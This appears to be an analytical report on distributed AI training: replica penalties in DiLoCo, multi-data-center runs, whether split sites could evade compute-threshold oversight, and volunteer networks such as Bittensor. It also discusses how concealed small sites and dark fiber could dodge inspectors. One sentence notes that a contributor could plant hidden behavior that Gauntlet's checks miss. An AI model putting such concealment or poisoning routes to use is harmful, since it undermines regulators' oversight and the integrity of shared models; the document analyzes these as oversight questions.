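*DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer can't fix this just by changing the learning rate. In its approximation of training with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, the noise in each update (ησ) and the effective length of training (Tη²) should both stay constant. Here η is the learning rate, σ is the noise in the gradient and T is the number of steps per replica.

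If a developer uses four times as many replicas without adding data or changing each replica's batch, T falls to a quarter. Doubling η restores the effective length of training but also doubles the noise. Leaving η unchanged keeps the noise the same but cuts the effective length to a quarter. If the developer instead keeps the same number of replicas and makes each one's batch four times as large, σ halves, so doubling η restores the effective length without increasing the noise.

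AdamW adds another difficulty because it rescales gradients before the replicas average their updates. Suppose one replica calculates a gradient of 3 for some weight and another calculates −1. Their average is 1, so the weight should move. If each replica first rescales its gradient to a size of 1, the two cancel and the weight doesn't move. AdamW does a milder version of this.

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from drift by making 64 replicas synchronize after every step. For a model with 178 million weights trained with AdamW, the loss was still 9.6 percent higher than in ordinary training. When the replicas took 30 steps between synchronizations, it was 11.4 percent higher. Drift evidently explains only a small part of the penalty with this many replicas, although the two sets of runs used different outer optimizers.

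Most of the error came from random noise. AdamW concentrates that noise in a few directions, often those in which the loss rises most steeply. Optimizers that spread the noise more evenly did much better. Compared with ordinary training using the same optimizer, training with 96 replicas of a model with 512 million weights raised loss by 12 percent with AdamW but only 2 percent with SPlus.

The 2 percent figure makes SPlus look somewhat better than it is, because another optimizer, SOAP, was better for ordinary training. Compared with SOAP on a single site, SPlus with 96 replicas had a 3.9 percent higher loss, a gap equivalent to about 2.2 times the compute. Both optimizers also need more memory than simpler ones, which is a drawback for small nodes.

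### What Google found with up to eight replicas

Charles and colleagues at Google trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. At each size they compared ordinary training with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight replicas. Every run at a given size used the same amount of data, and the replicas split each batch and synchronized every 30 steps. The team searched for the best learning rates and batch size in each case. It then used laws fitted to the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights, which were too expensive to tune.

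The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to ordinary training. The last column converts the eight-replica result into compute.

| Weights | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute needed with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 times |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 times |
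| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.3 times |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | |

DiLoCo with one replica saves no communication between sites, but it beat ordinary training at every size because of its occasional outer step with momentum. Two replicas overtook ordinary training between 1.3 and 2.4 billion weights. Four and eight replicas never did, although the gap shrank steadily up to 2.4 billion.

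It is less clear that the penalty keeps shrinking. The separate scaling laws for ordinary training and for four replicas cross at about 4 billion weights, so four replicas should have been ahead at 10 billion. They were still 0.3 percent behind, no better than at 2.4 billion. The team didn't tune the settings for the two largest models, which might explain this, but the results give little reason to assume that the penalty disappears at frontier scale.

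In Google's later experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo, models of up to 9 billion weights trained with eight replicas scored about the same on text benchmarks as models trained the ordinary way. But benchmarks are less sensitive than loss to small differences between models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, three ordinary runs of the same model with different simulated failure rates had average text scores between 69.7 and 70.1. Variation of that size could easily hide a loss penalty of around 1 percent.

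### Which findings hold up outside Google

The small penalties do. Horoi and colleagues, most of them at the Montreal institute Mila, used the same synchronization interval and ratio of tokens to weights on a different dataset. Their results are remarkably close to Google's:

| Replicas | Google, 180 million weights | Mila, 178 million | Google, 550 million | Mila, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
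| 1 | −0.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% | −0.1% |
| 2 | +0.3% | 0.0% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| 4 | +1.1% | +1.0% | +0.7% | +0.8% |
| 8 | +2.3% | +2.4% | +1.7% | +1.6% |

The Mila team reproduced the small advantage of one replica and the penalty for using more, which grows with the number of replicas and shrinks with model size. It did not test whether two replicas overtake ordinary training at several billion weights. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* compared methods with four and eight replicas, and ordinary training did best at 600 million and 1.5 billion weights, which agrees with Google's results for those replica counts.

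A less controlled test went much worse. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained a model of 600 million weights on three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometers apart. It reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a centralized run with the same number of steps. Its loss was about 6 percent higher, with at most three replicas. With two sites, perplexity was 37.5.

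Poor settings are probably part of the reason. The team took its outer learning rate and momentum from the original DiLoCo work, and raising the learning rate improved the centralized run from 28.2 to 24.5. Sites also joined and left during the three-site run. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well DiLoCo can perform at its best, though a team may get something similar on its first attempt.

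*DistP* also suggests that settings can matter more than the number of replicas. Jovanović and colleagues found good settings on a model of 29 million weights and used their rules to transfer those settings to one of 823 million. The loss was 8.1 percent lower than with the learning-rate rule from Charles and colleagues. But both runs were low-communication, and better settings can improve single-site training too, so the gain doesn't show that spread-out training now matches single-site training.

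### From eight replicas to 10,000 nodes

Epoch AI reads the study by Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI doesn't publish its working, but the study's combined law for N weights and M replicas gives a similar answer:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

With eight replicas, the last term multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or 1.024. To offset this, the model needs 1.28 times as many weights (8^(0.0116/0.0985)). Compute grows with the square of the number of weights, so compute has to rise by a factor of about 1.6. The measured losses for one and eight replicas give lower factors, 1.5 at 550 million weights and 1.4 at 2.4 billion, so 1.5 is a reasonable middle value.

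A naive way to extrapolate to 10,000 nodes is to assume that every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Going from one node to 10,000 takes log(10,000) / log(8), or 4.43, eightfold increases, and 1.5^4.43 is about 6, so the run would need about six times as much compute as a centralized run. The combined law gives almost nine times. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up for the loss by training for longer or using more hardware.

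The estimate may be much too low. Google's study stopped at eight replicas, and its simple power law was the least accurate of four formulas at predicting held-out losses. Horoi and colleagues went up to 128 replicas of their smaller model, and each doubling raised the loss by more than the previous one. With 8 replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 2.4 percent higher than that of ordinary training. The gap was 4.3 percent with 16 replicas, 6.8 percent with 32, 10.9 percent with 64 and 16.5 percent with 128.

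Epoch AI's rule implies that training with 64 replicas takes 1.5², or 2.25, times as much compute. The Mila losses convert to almost 9 times as much compute for a model with 178 million weights and almost 6 times as much for one with 512 million.

A likely reason is that each replica had very little data per step. The 128 replicas shared a batch of 524,000 tokens, or about 4,000 each. Larger models use larger batches, but 10,000 replicas would still get little data each. Even DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens would give each of them only 6,300. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows roughly with M^0.34, where M is the number of replicas, so eight times as many replicas should share a batch only about twice as large.

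Six times could also be too high. Most of the tests with dozens of replicas used small models, and the penalty is smaller for larger models. Averaging methods are also improving. Horoi and colleagues developed IsoLoCo, which evens out the averaged update so that a few directions don't dominate it. With 64 replicas of the 512-million-weight model, it cut the penalty from 8.7 percent to 3.2 percent, and the remaining penalty is equivalent to about 1.9 times the compute. Belilovsky and colleagues improved both DiLoCo and IsoLoCo by about another 1.2 percent by making AdamW's running averages longer as the number of replicas grew.

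Training on 10,000 nodes doesn't require 10,000 copies of the model. Several nodes can share one copy, which leaves fewer copies to average but means those nodes must exchange much more data. The experiments don't show how much would be lost with 10,000 separate copies at frontier scale, so a figure of six times is best treated as a placeholder.

### Limited memory and overtraining

Memory also limits the size of the model when each node holds a complete replica. At 12 bytes per weight, a machine with eight H100s could hold at most 53 billion weights. The practical limit is lower because gradients and intermediate results also take up memory. Adding more machines increases the run's computing power but doesn't let any of them hold a larger model.

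The developer can still use the extra computing power by training the small model on more data. Training on far more than the efficient ratio of about 20 tokens per weight is called overtraining. The model keeps improving, but each added operation helps less than it would in a larger model.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, provide a law that puts numbers on this. They re-estimated it from data in the 2022 DeepMind study behind the 20-to-1 ratio:

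L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first term is a floor that no model can go below. The second is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. More data reduces only the third term. For a model of 50 billion weights, the law gives these results:

| Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Training compute | Quality-adjusted compute | Share kept |
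|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 100% |
| 10 trillion | 200 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 60% |
| 100 trillion | 2,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 16% |

Ten times as much compute still increases the run's effective compute sixfold. The next tenfold increase raises it less than threefold, even if the developer can find 100 trillion useful tokens. Even with unlimited data, the model would only match an efficient run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures exclude the replica penalty, which would reduce effective compute further.

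However, comparing such a run with the most efficient one overstates the disadvantage, because developers overtrain on purpose. Charles and colleagues note that this makes sense when a developer cares about the cost of running the model, since a smaller model needs less arithmetic for each token it processes or generates. By the same law, a run of 10^25 FLOP would ideally produce a model with about 310 billion weights. Halving the model's size and using the saved compute to train on more data would lose only about 15 percent of the quality-adjusted compute and halve the arithmetic for every later query.

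Llama 3.1-405B, with 39 tokens per weight, is only mildly overtrained. Small models are often overtrained much more heavily. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model of 2 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 700 per weight. Its 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP are worth about a third of that amount under the law. A memory limit does no extra harm to a developer who wanted a model that small anyway, but it matters a great deal to one trying to build the most capable model possible.

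Overtraining doesn't seem to make the replica penalty worse. Charles and colleagues trained with up to 16 times the efficient amount of data and up to four replicas, and DiLoCo's results relative to ordinary training hardly changed. Google later trained a 5-billion-weight model with eight replicas on a trillion tokens, ten times the efficient amount, and it did about as well on text as a model trained the ordinary way.

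Developers can avoid the memory limit by splitting the model between nodes, as Avraham and colleagues did, but the nodes must then exchange data during every update.

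## Does training across several company data centers escape detection?

A company with several large data centers can usually pay for links fast enough to pool the gradients after every update, as chips in one building do. This avoids the quality losses that come from infrequent or compressed exchanges, so the model should be as good as one trained at a single site. Training takes only a little longer.

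### Why companies spread out a run

Electricity is the main reason to spread training across several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, who said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 MW or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, so they may prefer several smaller contracts in different regions.

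The grid has spare capacity, but it is scattered. Utilities build enough plants to meet peak demand, so some sit idle for most of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if those centers cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building its second Fairwater training site so far from the first.

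Resilience is a weaker reason to spread training across sites. With a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites keep training when one fails. But if the sites synchronize after every update, a broken link can stop them all, and Epoch AI counts the extra links as a disadvantage. Epoch expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power, because single campuses are simpler to run and also suit training methods that need more communication.

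### What companies have done so far

Google trained the first Gemini models "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", according to the Google executive Thomas Kurian (quoted in Lockwood, *multicluster training*). Each group of 4,096 chips held one replica of the model, and the groups synchronized by data parallelism. The distances between the sites are unclear. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles apart, with another some 50 miles away. Epoch AI suspects that Google used two to four neighboring buildings for the later Gemini 2.5.

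OpenAI's GPT-4.5 needed more compute than one cluster could provide. "We had to go to multicluster training," said Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, in an interview excerpted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Two clusters can be on the same campus, so the remark doesn't establish that the run spanned a long distance.

In a published test, Nvidia trained a model of 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, first in a single data center in Chicago and then with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. The two sites are about 1,000 km apart, and a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Each center first added up its own gradients so that only the totals crossed the long link, and the software sent those totals in pieces while the chips kept computing. The chips achieved 49 percent of their rated speed in the split run, compared with 51 percent at the single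 site, so the split run kept over 96 percent of the throughput.

Patel and colleagues expected the 43-millisecond round trip between the US coasts to be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronized training. Nvidia's result at half that delay suggests they were too pessimistic, although Nvidia used 3,072 chips, a small cluster by current standards.

Meta works at a much larger scale. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, but since Llama 4 has run jobs on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. About 11 percent of the traffic passes between buildings. Nearly all of it arrives within 85 microseconds, the time light takes to travel about 17 km through fiber, so the buildings must be fairly close together.

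Limits on power and cooling are now pushing Meta to spread training runs over regions that may be more than 200 km apart, and its engineers have tested links with spools of fiber up to 500 km long. In practice, they rule out DiLoCo and similar methods and consider only "lossless" ones, which don't change the result of the training, because other methods would make it harder for the model's developers to find errors.

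*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's newest cluster, in New Albany, Ohio. The cluster links hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings so that they work as one machine, and its first phase trained Meta's Muse Wonder models.

Microsoft has connected data centers over the longest distance. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a dedicated network lets them work on the same training job. In its announcement, Microsoft does not name any model trained across both sites. The frontier runs with the best public documentation took place within one campus or region, while the evidence for longer distances comes from tests and from networks that companies have built for future runs.

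### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out whether a company could use 10 GW for one training run without a 10 GW site. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, and imagined a data center near each one, all connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Together the sites would hold about 51,000 server racks with 3.7 million Nvidia chips. In 100 days, at 30 percent of their rated speed, the chips could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 500 times California's compute threshold.

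The imagined model has 72 trillion weights, of which it uses 4 trillion for any one token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites use ordinary data parallelism, so the network has to carry a full gradient at every update:

1. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each update can take 4.8 seconds.
2. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add at most 5 percent to that, or about 250 milliseconds.
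3. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fiber.
4. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 million gigabits. Links of 6 million gigabits per second send it in about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange therefore fits within the limit. Even if every chip sat idle while the data traveled, the run would take no more than five extra days. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but they are still cheap compared with everything else:

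| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Fiber, including installation | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Servers | $150 billion |

The network accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the total cost. This estimate is theoretical, and its batch size is extrapolated from much smaller runs. Epoch AI also doubts that these particular plants could supply so much capacity, and it expects permits for fiber across many states to be complicated. But the network could cost ten times as much and still be a minor expense.

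### Could a company hide one of these sites?

The design would spread 10,000 MW across 23 sites, an average of about 435 MW each, with the smallest drawing about 300 MW. Epoch AI's public database already aims to cover new US data centers of roughly 100 MW, so a 435 MW site would be about as hard to hide as the large data centers that outsiders already track.

The power plants' output would be another clue. Epoch AI found the spare capacity by using US government data to compare how much electricity each plant generated with how much it could generate. The plant with the most to spare, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of what it could in a year. If a data center opened nearby and the plant began to run day and night, the same data would show the increase.

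The average site would have the computing capacity of about 400,000 H100s, and the smallest would have that of about 280,000. The reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order was equal to about 101,000 H100s. To keep every site below that threshold, the company would need more than 90 sites, each still drawing around 100 MW. Epoch AI mentions networks of more than 1,000 sites only in passing, and says such small data centers would have little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them".

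### The argument from concentrated ownership

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to oversee AI, think that fears about multi-data-center training are overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* sets out their case. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even when they combine several locations. That is few enough for a government to track their chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The sites are too big to build in secret. If a developer made them small enough to hide, it would need huge amounts of fiber to connect them, and the construction work would reveal the project.

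The claim about ownership is convincing at frontier scale, because Epoch AI's design costs around $240 billion, which very few organizations could raise. But a company can train a frontier model in data centers that belong to someone else, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so a list of owners would not identify every developer. Companies other than the technology giants also link sites. The AI infrastructure company WhiteFiber, for example, joined two data centers 83 km apart into one cluster with help from DriveNets, a networking company.

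The claim is much weaker for runs that only just exceed a legal threshold. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes, a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs 20 MW, one five-hundredth of the 10 GW design. That is enough power for about 100 racks of servers, which cost around $300 million and which many companies and most governments could afford. If the run were split among 23 sites, each would draw less than 1 MW, far too little to stand out in a satellite image.

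Frontier models will become easier to track as they need more compute, as Transformer expects, but a fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to reach every year.

Purchase records have a similar limit. They would reveal a company that bought millions of chips, wherever it put them, but the 100 racks contain only about 7,300 chips, with roughly 0.1 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 had been sold worldwide. The records also don't show where the chips are now or how they are being used.

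Fiber is the least reliable clue, even without low-communication training. Most of the cost of laying cable on land is digging the trench, so companies lay hundreds or thousands of fiber pairs at a time and leave many unused. Patel and colleagues found that most US metropolitan areas still had plenty of this "dark" fiber in 2024, and that cables run along most major roads, railways and power lines. Microsoft built some of its 120,000 miles of dedicated AI fiber and repurposed cables it had acquired years earlier for the rest. WhiteFiber's connection runs entirely over dark fiber and carries 136 terabits per second (Tbit/s), according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026).

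Low-communication methods would reduce the need for new cables much further. Streaming DiLoCo cut traffic 400-fold in its developers' largest test. A similar reduction would cut the capacity needed for each link in Epoch AI's design from 6,000 Tbit/s to 15. One pair of fibers in that design carries 51 Tbit/s, so each link could use a single pair instead of about 120. A developer could probably rent that much capacity instead of laying new cable.

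This would mean a worse model or a longer run. Google's scaling law for DiLoCo, extended from eight replicas to 23, implies that the run would need about twice as much compute. A company with nothing to hide would hardly double the compute for a $240 billion cluster to save $410 million on its network. Large fiber projects are therefore most likely to reveal companies that are training openly, since a developer trying to hide has a reason to avoid them and is able to.

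Reinforcement learning also weakens the fiber argument, as Transformer acknowledges, because the chips that generate attempts at tasks exchange little data. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10 GW run to go toward such attempts and synthetic data, but it modeled only pretraining because it considered that the hardest case. A company could generate the attempts and synthetic data at sites with ordinary network connections. Large sites would still be easy to see, but an observer would have even less reason to associate them with each other.

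### What changes for an inspector

Connecting a data center to others does not hide the building. Fairwater Atlanta began operating in October 2025 as part of Microsoft's linked network. By early December, Lee (2025) had estimated for Epoch AI that it could carry out 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

A single-site estimate describes only what that site could do alone. If two linked sites each perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train the same model, an inspector who compares each site separately with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would pass both, although the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the limit. Inspectors would have to cover more sites, 23 in Epoch AI's design, and add up the compute each one contributed to the model.

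How much inspectors could learn at one site depends on how the company divided the work. In Nvidia's test and Epoch AI's design, every site trains a copy of the whole model. An inspector with access to one site's training records could learn the model's size and how many updates it has received, and perhaps use these to estimate the total compute.

A company can instead give each building only some of the model's layers. Li and colleagues found that this works better for mixture-of-experts models with many experts. These models use only part of their weights for each token. The inspector would then find only part of a model and would need records from the other buildings to know which model it belonged to. If the company rented the buildings from several cloud providers, the records would be divided among the providers.

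## How large can training by volunteers and open networks become?

Open networks have trained only models that are small by frontier standards. The largest, Covenant-72B, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of 2025 and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The main obstacle to bigger runs is now a shortage of chips rather than slow connections, and how many chips organizers can get depends a good deal on whether they pay for them.

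### The largest public runs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 nodes, with 112 H100s in total. Another startup, Nous Research, followed with Consilience 40B. Covenant-72B came from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors, who call themselves miners, in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for useful computing. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each with its own task and rules. Templar, a subnet run by the company Covenant AI, began training Covenant-72B on September 12, 2025, after practice runs on models of 1 to 8 billion weights.

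Lidin and colleagues tested all three models alongside two trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so random guessing yields a score of about 25. The compute figures use the 6ND formula.

| Model | Where trained | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
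| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2-70B on this exam with a little over half the compute. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6 against 84.3. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant AI had the advantage of newer training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does make a very large penalty unlikely at this scale. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with this sort of model in 2023 or 2024.

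Consilience did no better than guessing. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research described the model's training run as proof that its Psyche network could train a large model over the internet, and said it would now move "from provability to performance". Its plans included using Psyche to refine a 36-billion-weight model from ByteDance.

Prime Intellect also refined an existing model, QwQ-32B, to make INTELLECT-2. It collected attempts at problems from more than 800 nodes and used them for asynchronous reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though this may be a problem with reinforcement learning methods generally. The company then trained the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

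Pluralis's models are smaller. Epoch AI lists one with 8 billion weights and another, trained on a volunteer network, with 7.5 billion. The later Agora model has 8.6 billion weights. Training it on 500 billion tokens, the number in its developers' traffic estimate, would have taken about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Volunteers with data-center hardware

Few of the chips in the largest volunteer runs are in home computers left on overnight. Contributors to an early Prime Intellect project were in effect donating money, because they could take part only by renting H100s through the company's own platform, at around $20 an hour, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*

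Bittensor rewarded the contributors to Covenant-72B for the use of their machines, each with at least eight B200 chips. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rental price of such a machine at about $50 an hour in mid-2026 and concludes that "almost no one can join". Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which is building a rival system, but the objection follows from the price.

Under the settings that Lidin and colleagues published, a round with the average number of contributors processed about 200 million tokens. Training on 1.1 trillion tokens therefore took about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes, or 81 days of continuous training. An average of 24 participants were active at a time, and renting 24 machines for 81 days at Cruz's price would cost roughly $2.3 million. That is cheap for a model of this size, but the run is a commercial operation, and most people who can afford to take part have access to a data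 center.

Macrocosmos wants to make contributing cheaper by splitting the model between contributors, so that each needs only one chip. Its Orion-100B run trained a model of 100 billion weights on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip that cost $1.25 an hour to rent. The chips were in five US data centers and processed data about 65 percent as fast as they would have in one place. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. By then it had used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. The run is good evidence that the technique works with a large model, but because Macrocosmos rented the chips itself, it provides little evidence about whether strangers would supply them.

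Runs that do use people's own computers are far smaller. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes an open run on the Macrocosmos system that began on June 3, 2026. The model has 3 billion weights, and training it on the target of 50 billion tokens would take 9 × 10^20 FLOP. CrowdGPT, a project from December 2026 that also uses home computers, distributes its model as a file of about 1 gigabyte at 16 bits per weight, which implies around half a billion weights.

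Gaming computers could become a larger source of chips if a big company organized them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) reports that Microsoft has applied to patent a way of training AI on idle gaming PCs and possibly rewarding their owners. A patent application is weak evidence that Microsoft will build such a service.

### Checking work from strangers

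Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B training run without approval, and the rewards gave people a reason to cheat. Earlier, in June 2025, Macrocosmos had let anyone join a training run for a model with 15 billion weights, but a combination of overload and deliberate attacks brought the run down almost immediately.

A network could repeat every contributor's calculations, but then it would need twice the hardware. Covenant AI's software, Gauntlet, tests samples of the work instead:

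1. Each participant trains on data assigned to it and uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient to cloud storage.
2. A program called the validator checks that every participant is responding and is working from the current version of the model.
3. For some of the participants, the validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of data, applies the participant's update and measures the loss again. A larger improvement earns a higher score.
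4. The validator compares the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. If the update helps more with the other data, the participant may have copied someone else's work, and it receives a negative score.
5. The validator combines these results with the participant's past record and selects up to 20 updates for everyone to download and average.

The software also rescales each update relative to the median size, so that nobody can take over the model by sending an enormous update. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. Keeping some participants in reserve made it possible to replace dropouts quickly.

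These checks establish that an update makes the model better at predicting text. But a participant could perhaps lower the loss while also teaching the model some hidden behavior, and none of the five steps tests for that.

Bittensor has since tried a simpler arrangement, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Miners on the subnet now called Teutonic (formerly Templar) each take the best existing model, train it however they like and submit the result. The evaluator runs the old and new models on the same text and declares the new one "king" only if it beats the old one by a set margin, after allowing for chance. Between June 2 and August 10, 2026, the subnet ran 2,163 of these comparisons, and the new model won 203.

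Checking a finished model takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to trust the miner. But the miners no longer pool their chips in a single run, so each has to improve the whole model alone, and the work of the losing challengers is wasted.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI compared the growth of decentralized and frontier training. The largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. The frontier was ahead by a factor of about 1,000. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5, or 4, each year:

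log(1,000) / log(4) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. On either figure, decentralized training would catch up around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

Epoch doesn't expect this to happen, although it is optimistic about the engineering. INTELLECT-1 sent every number in its pseudo-gradients at 8 bits. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut the traffic eightfold, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. In an efficient run, compute grows with the square of model size, so that model would use 64 times as much compute. Sending data while the chips keep working could double the model's size, which would multiply compute by another factor of four. Together these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with some loss of quality.

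An open network may not be able to gather enough chips to keep up with frontier training runs. If those runs grew fivefold a year, they would go from about 6 × 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^30 in five years. Epoch AI looked at two earlier successes to judge how much hardware a network might gather.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. Sustained for 100 days, that speed would provide 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about enough to train a leading model of the GPT-4 generation. According to Kryś and colleagues, the project's hardware consisted of 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPUs. Together, they had the rated speed of about 2,500 H100s.

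The estimate of 2 × 10^25 also assumes that the machines run at their full rated speed. At 30 percent of that speed, which Epoch assumes for a large data center, the total would be 6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn against treating Folding@home's speed as equivalent to AI training speed, because the computing work is so different. But home graphics cards have become much faster since the project's peak in 2020, so the same number of people could now contribute far more.

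Bitcoin suggests a much higher ceiling. Its miners had built equipment worth roughly $30 billion, which Epoch AI estimates would pay for a 1 GW AI data center capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, but the comparison indicates how much people will invest in hardware if a network pays them well enough. To reach this ceiling, a Bittensor-like network would have to make AI training as profitable as Bitcoin mining has been, which is a strong assumption.

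Even the Bitcoin ceiling is more than 600 times too low for a network to catch the frontier in 2030. Epoch concludes from the two comparisons that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It suggests that the current growth could last three to six years. That seems too long, because at the current rate of 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8.

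Epoch also appears to overstate the Templar network's effective speed by a factor of ten. It gives a figure of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 1/300 of a leading data center's speed. Lidin and colleagues report that each participant trained on batches of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens and took 30 steps in 20 minutes. For 20 participants and 72 billion weights, this gives 8.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Folding@home's peak speed was about 29 times this result, which fits Epoch's own estimate of 30-fold growth, but less than three times Epoch's published figure. The leading data center was therefore probably about 3,500 times faster than the network.

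### No larger run in 2026

If decentralized training had kept growing 20-fold a year from Consilience's 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the largest run would now use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. No network appears to have completed a run that large. Covenant-72B is still the largest. It used 1.7 times Consilience's compute and was already under way when Epoch AI made its forecast. One year is a short test, but the results support Epoch's doubts about the trend.

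Bittensor announced a much larger training run. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported in April that Teutonic would train a model with a trillion weights in mid-to-late May. Even BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, called this a research problem "with a marketing-grade deadline".

The schedule was unrealistic with the hardware that trained Covenant-72B. If the new model used all its weights for every token, training it on just 1.1 trillion tokens would take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about two and a half years at the speed calculated above. An efficient run, with 20 tokens per weight, would take more than 40 years. Using only some of the weights for each token would shorten training, but the network would still have needed far more chips to meet the schedule.

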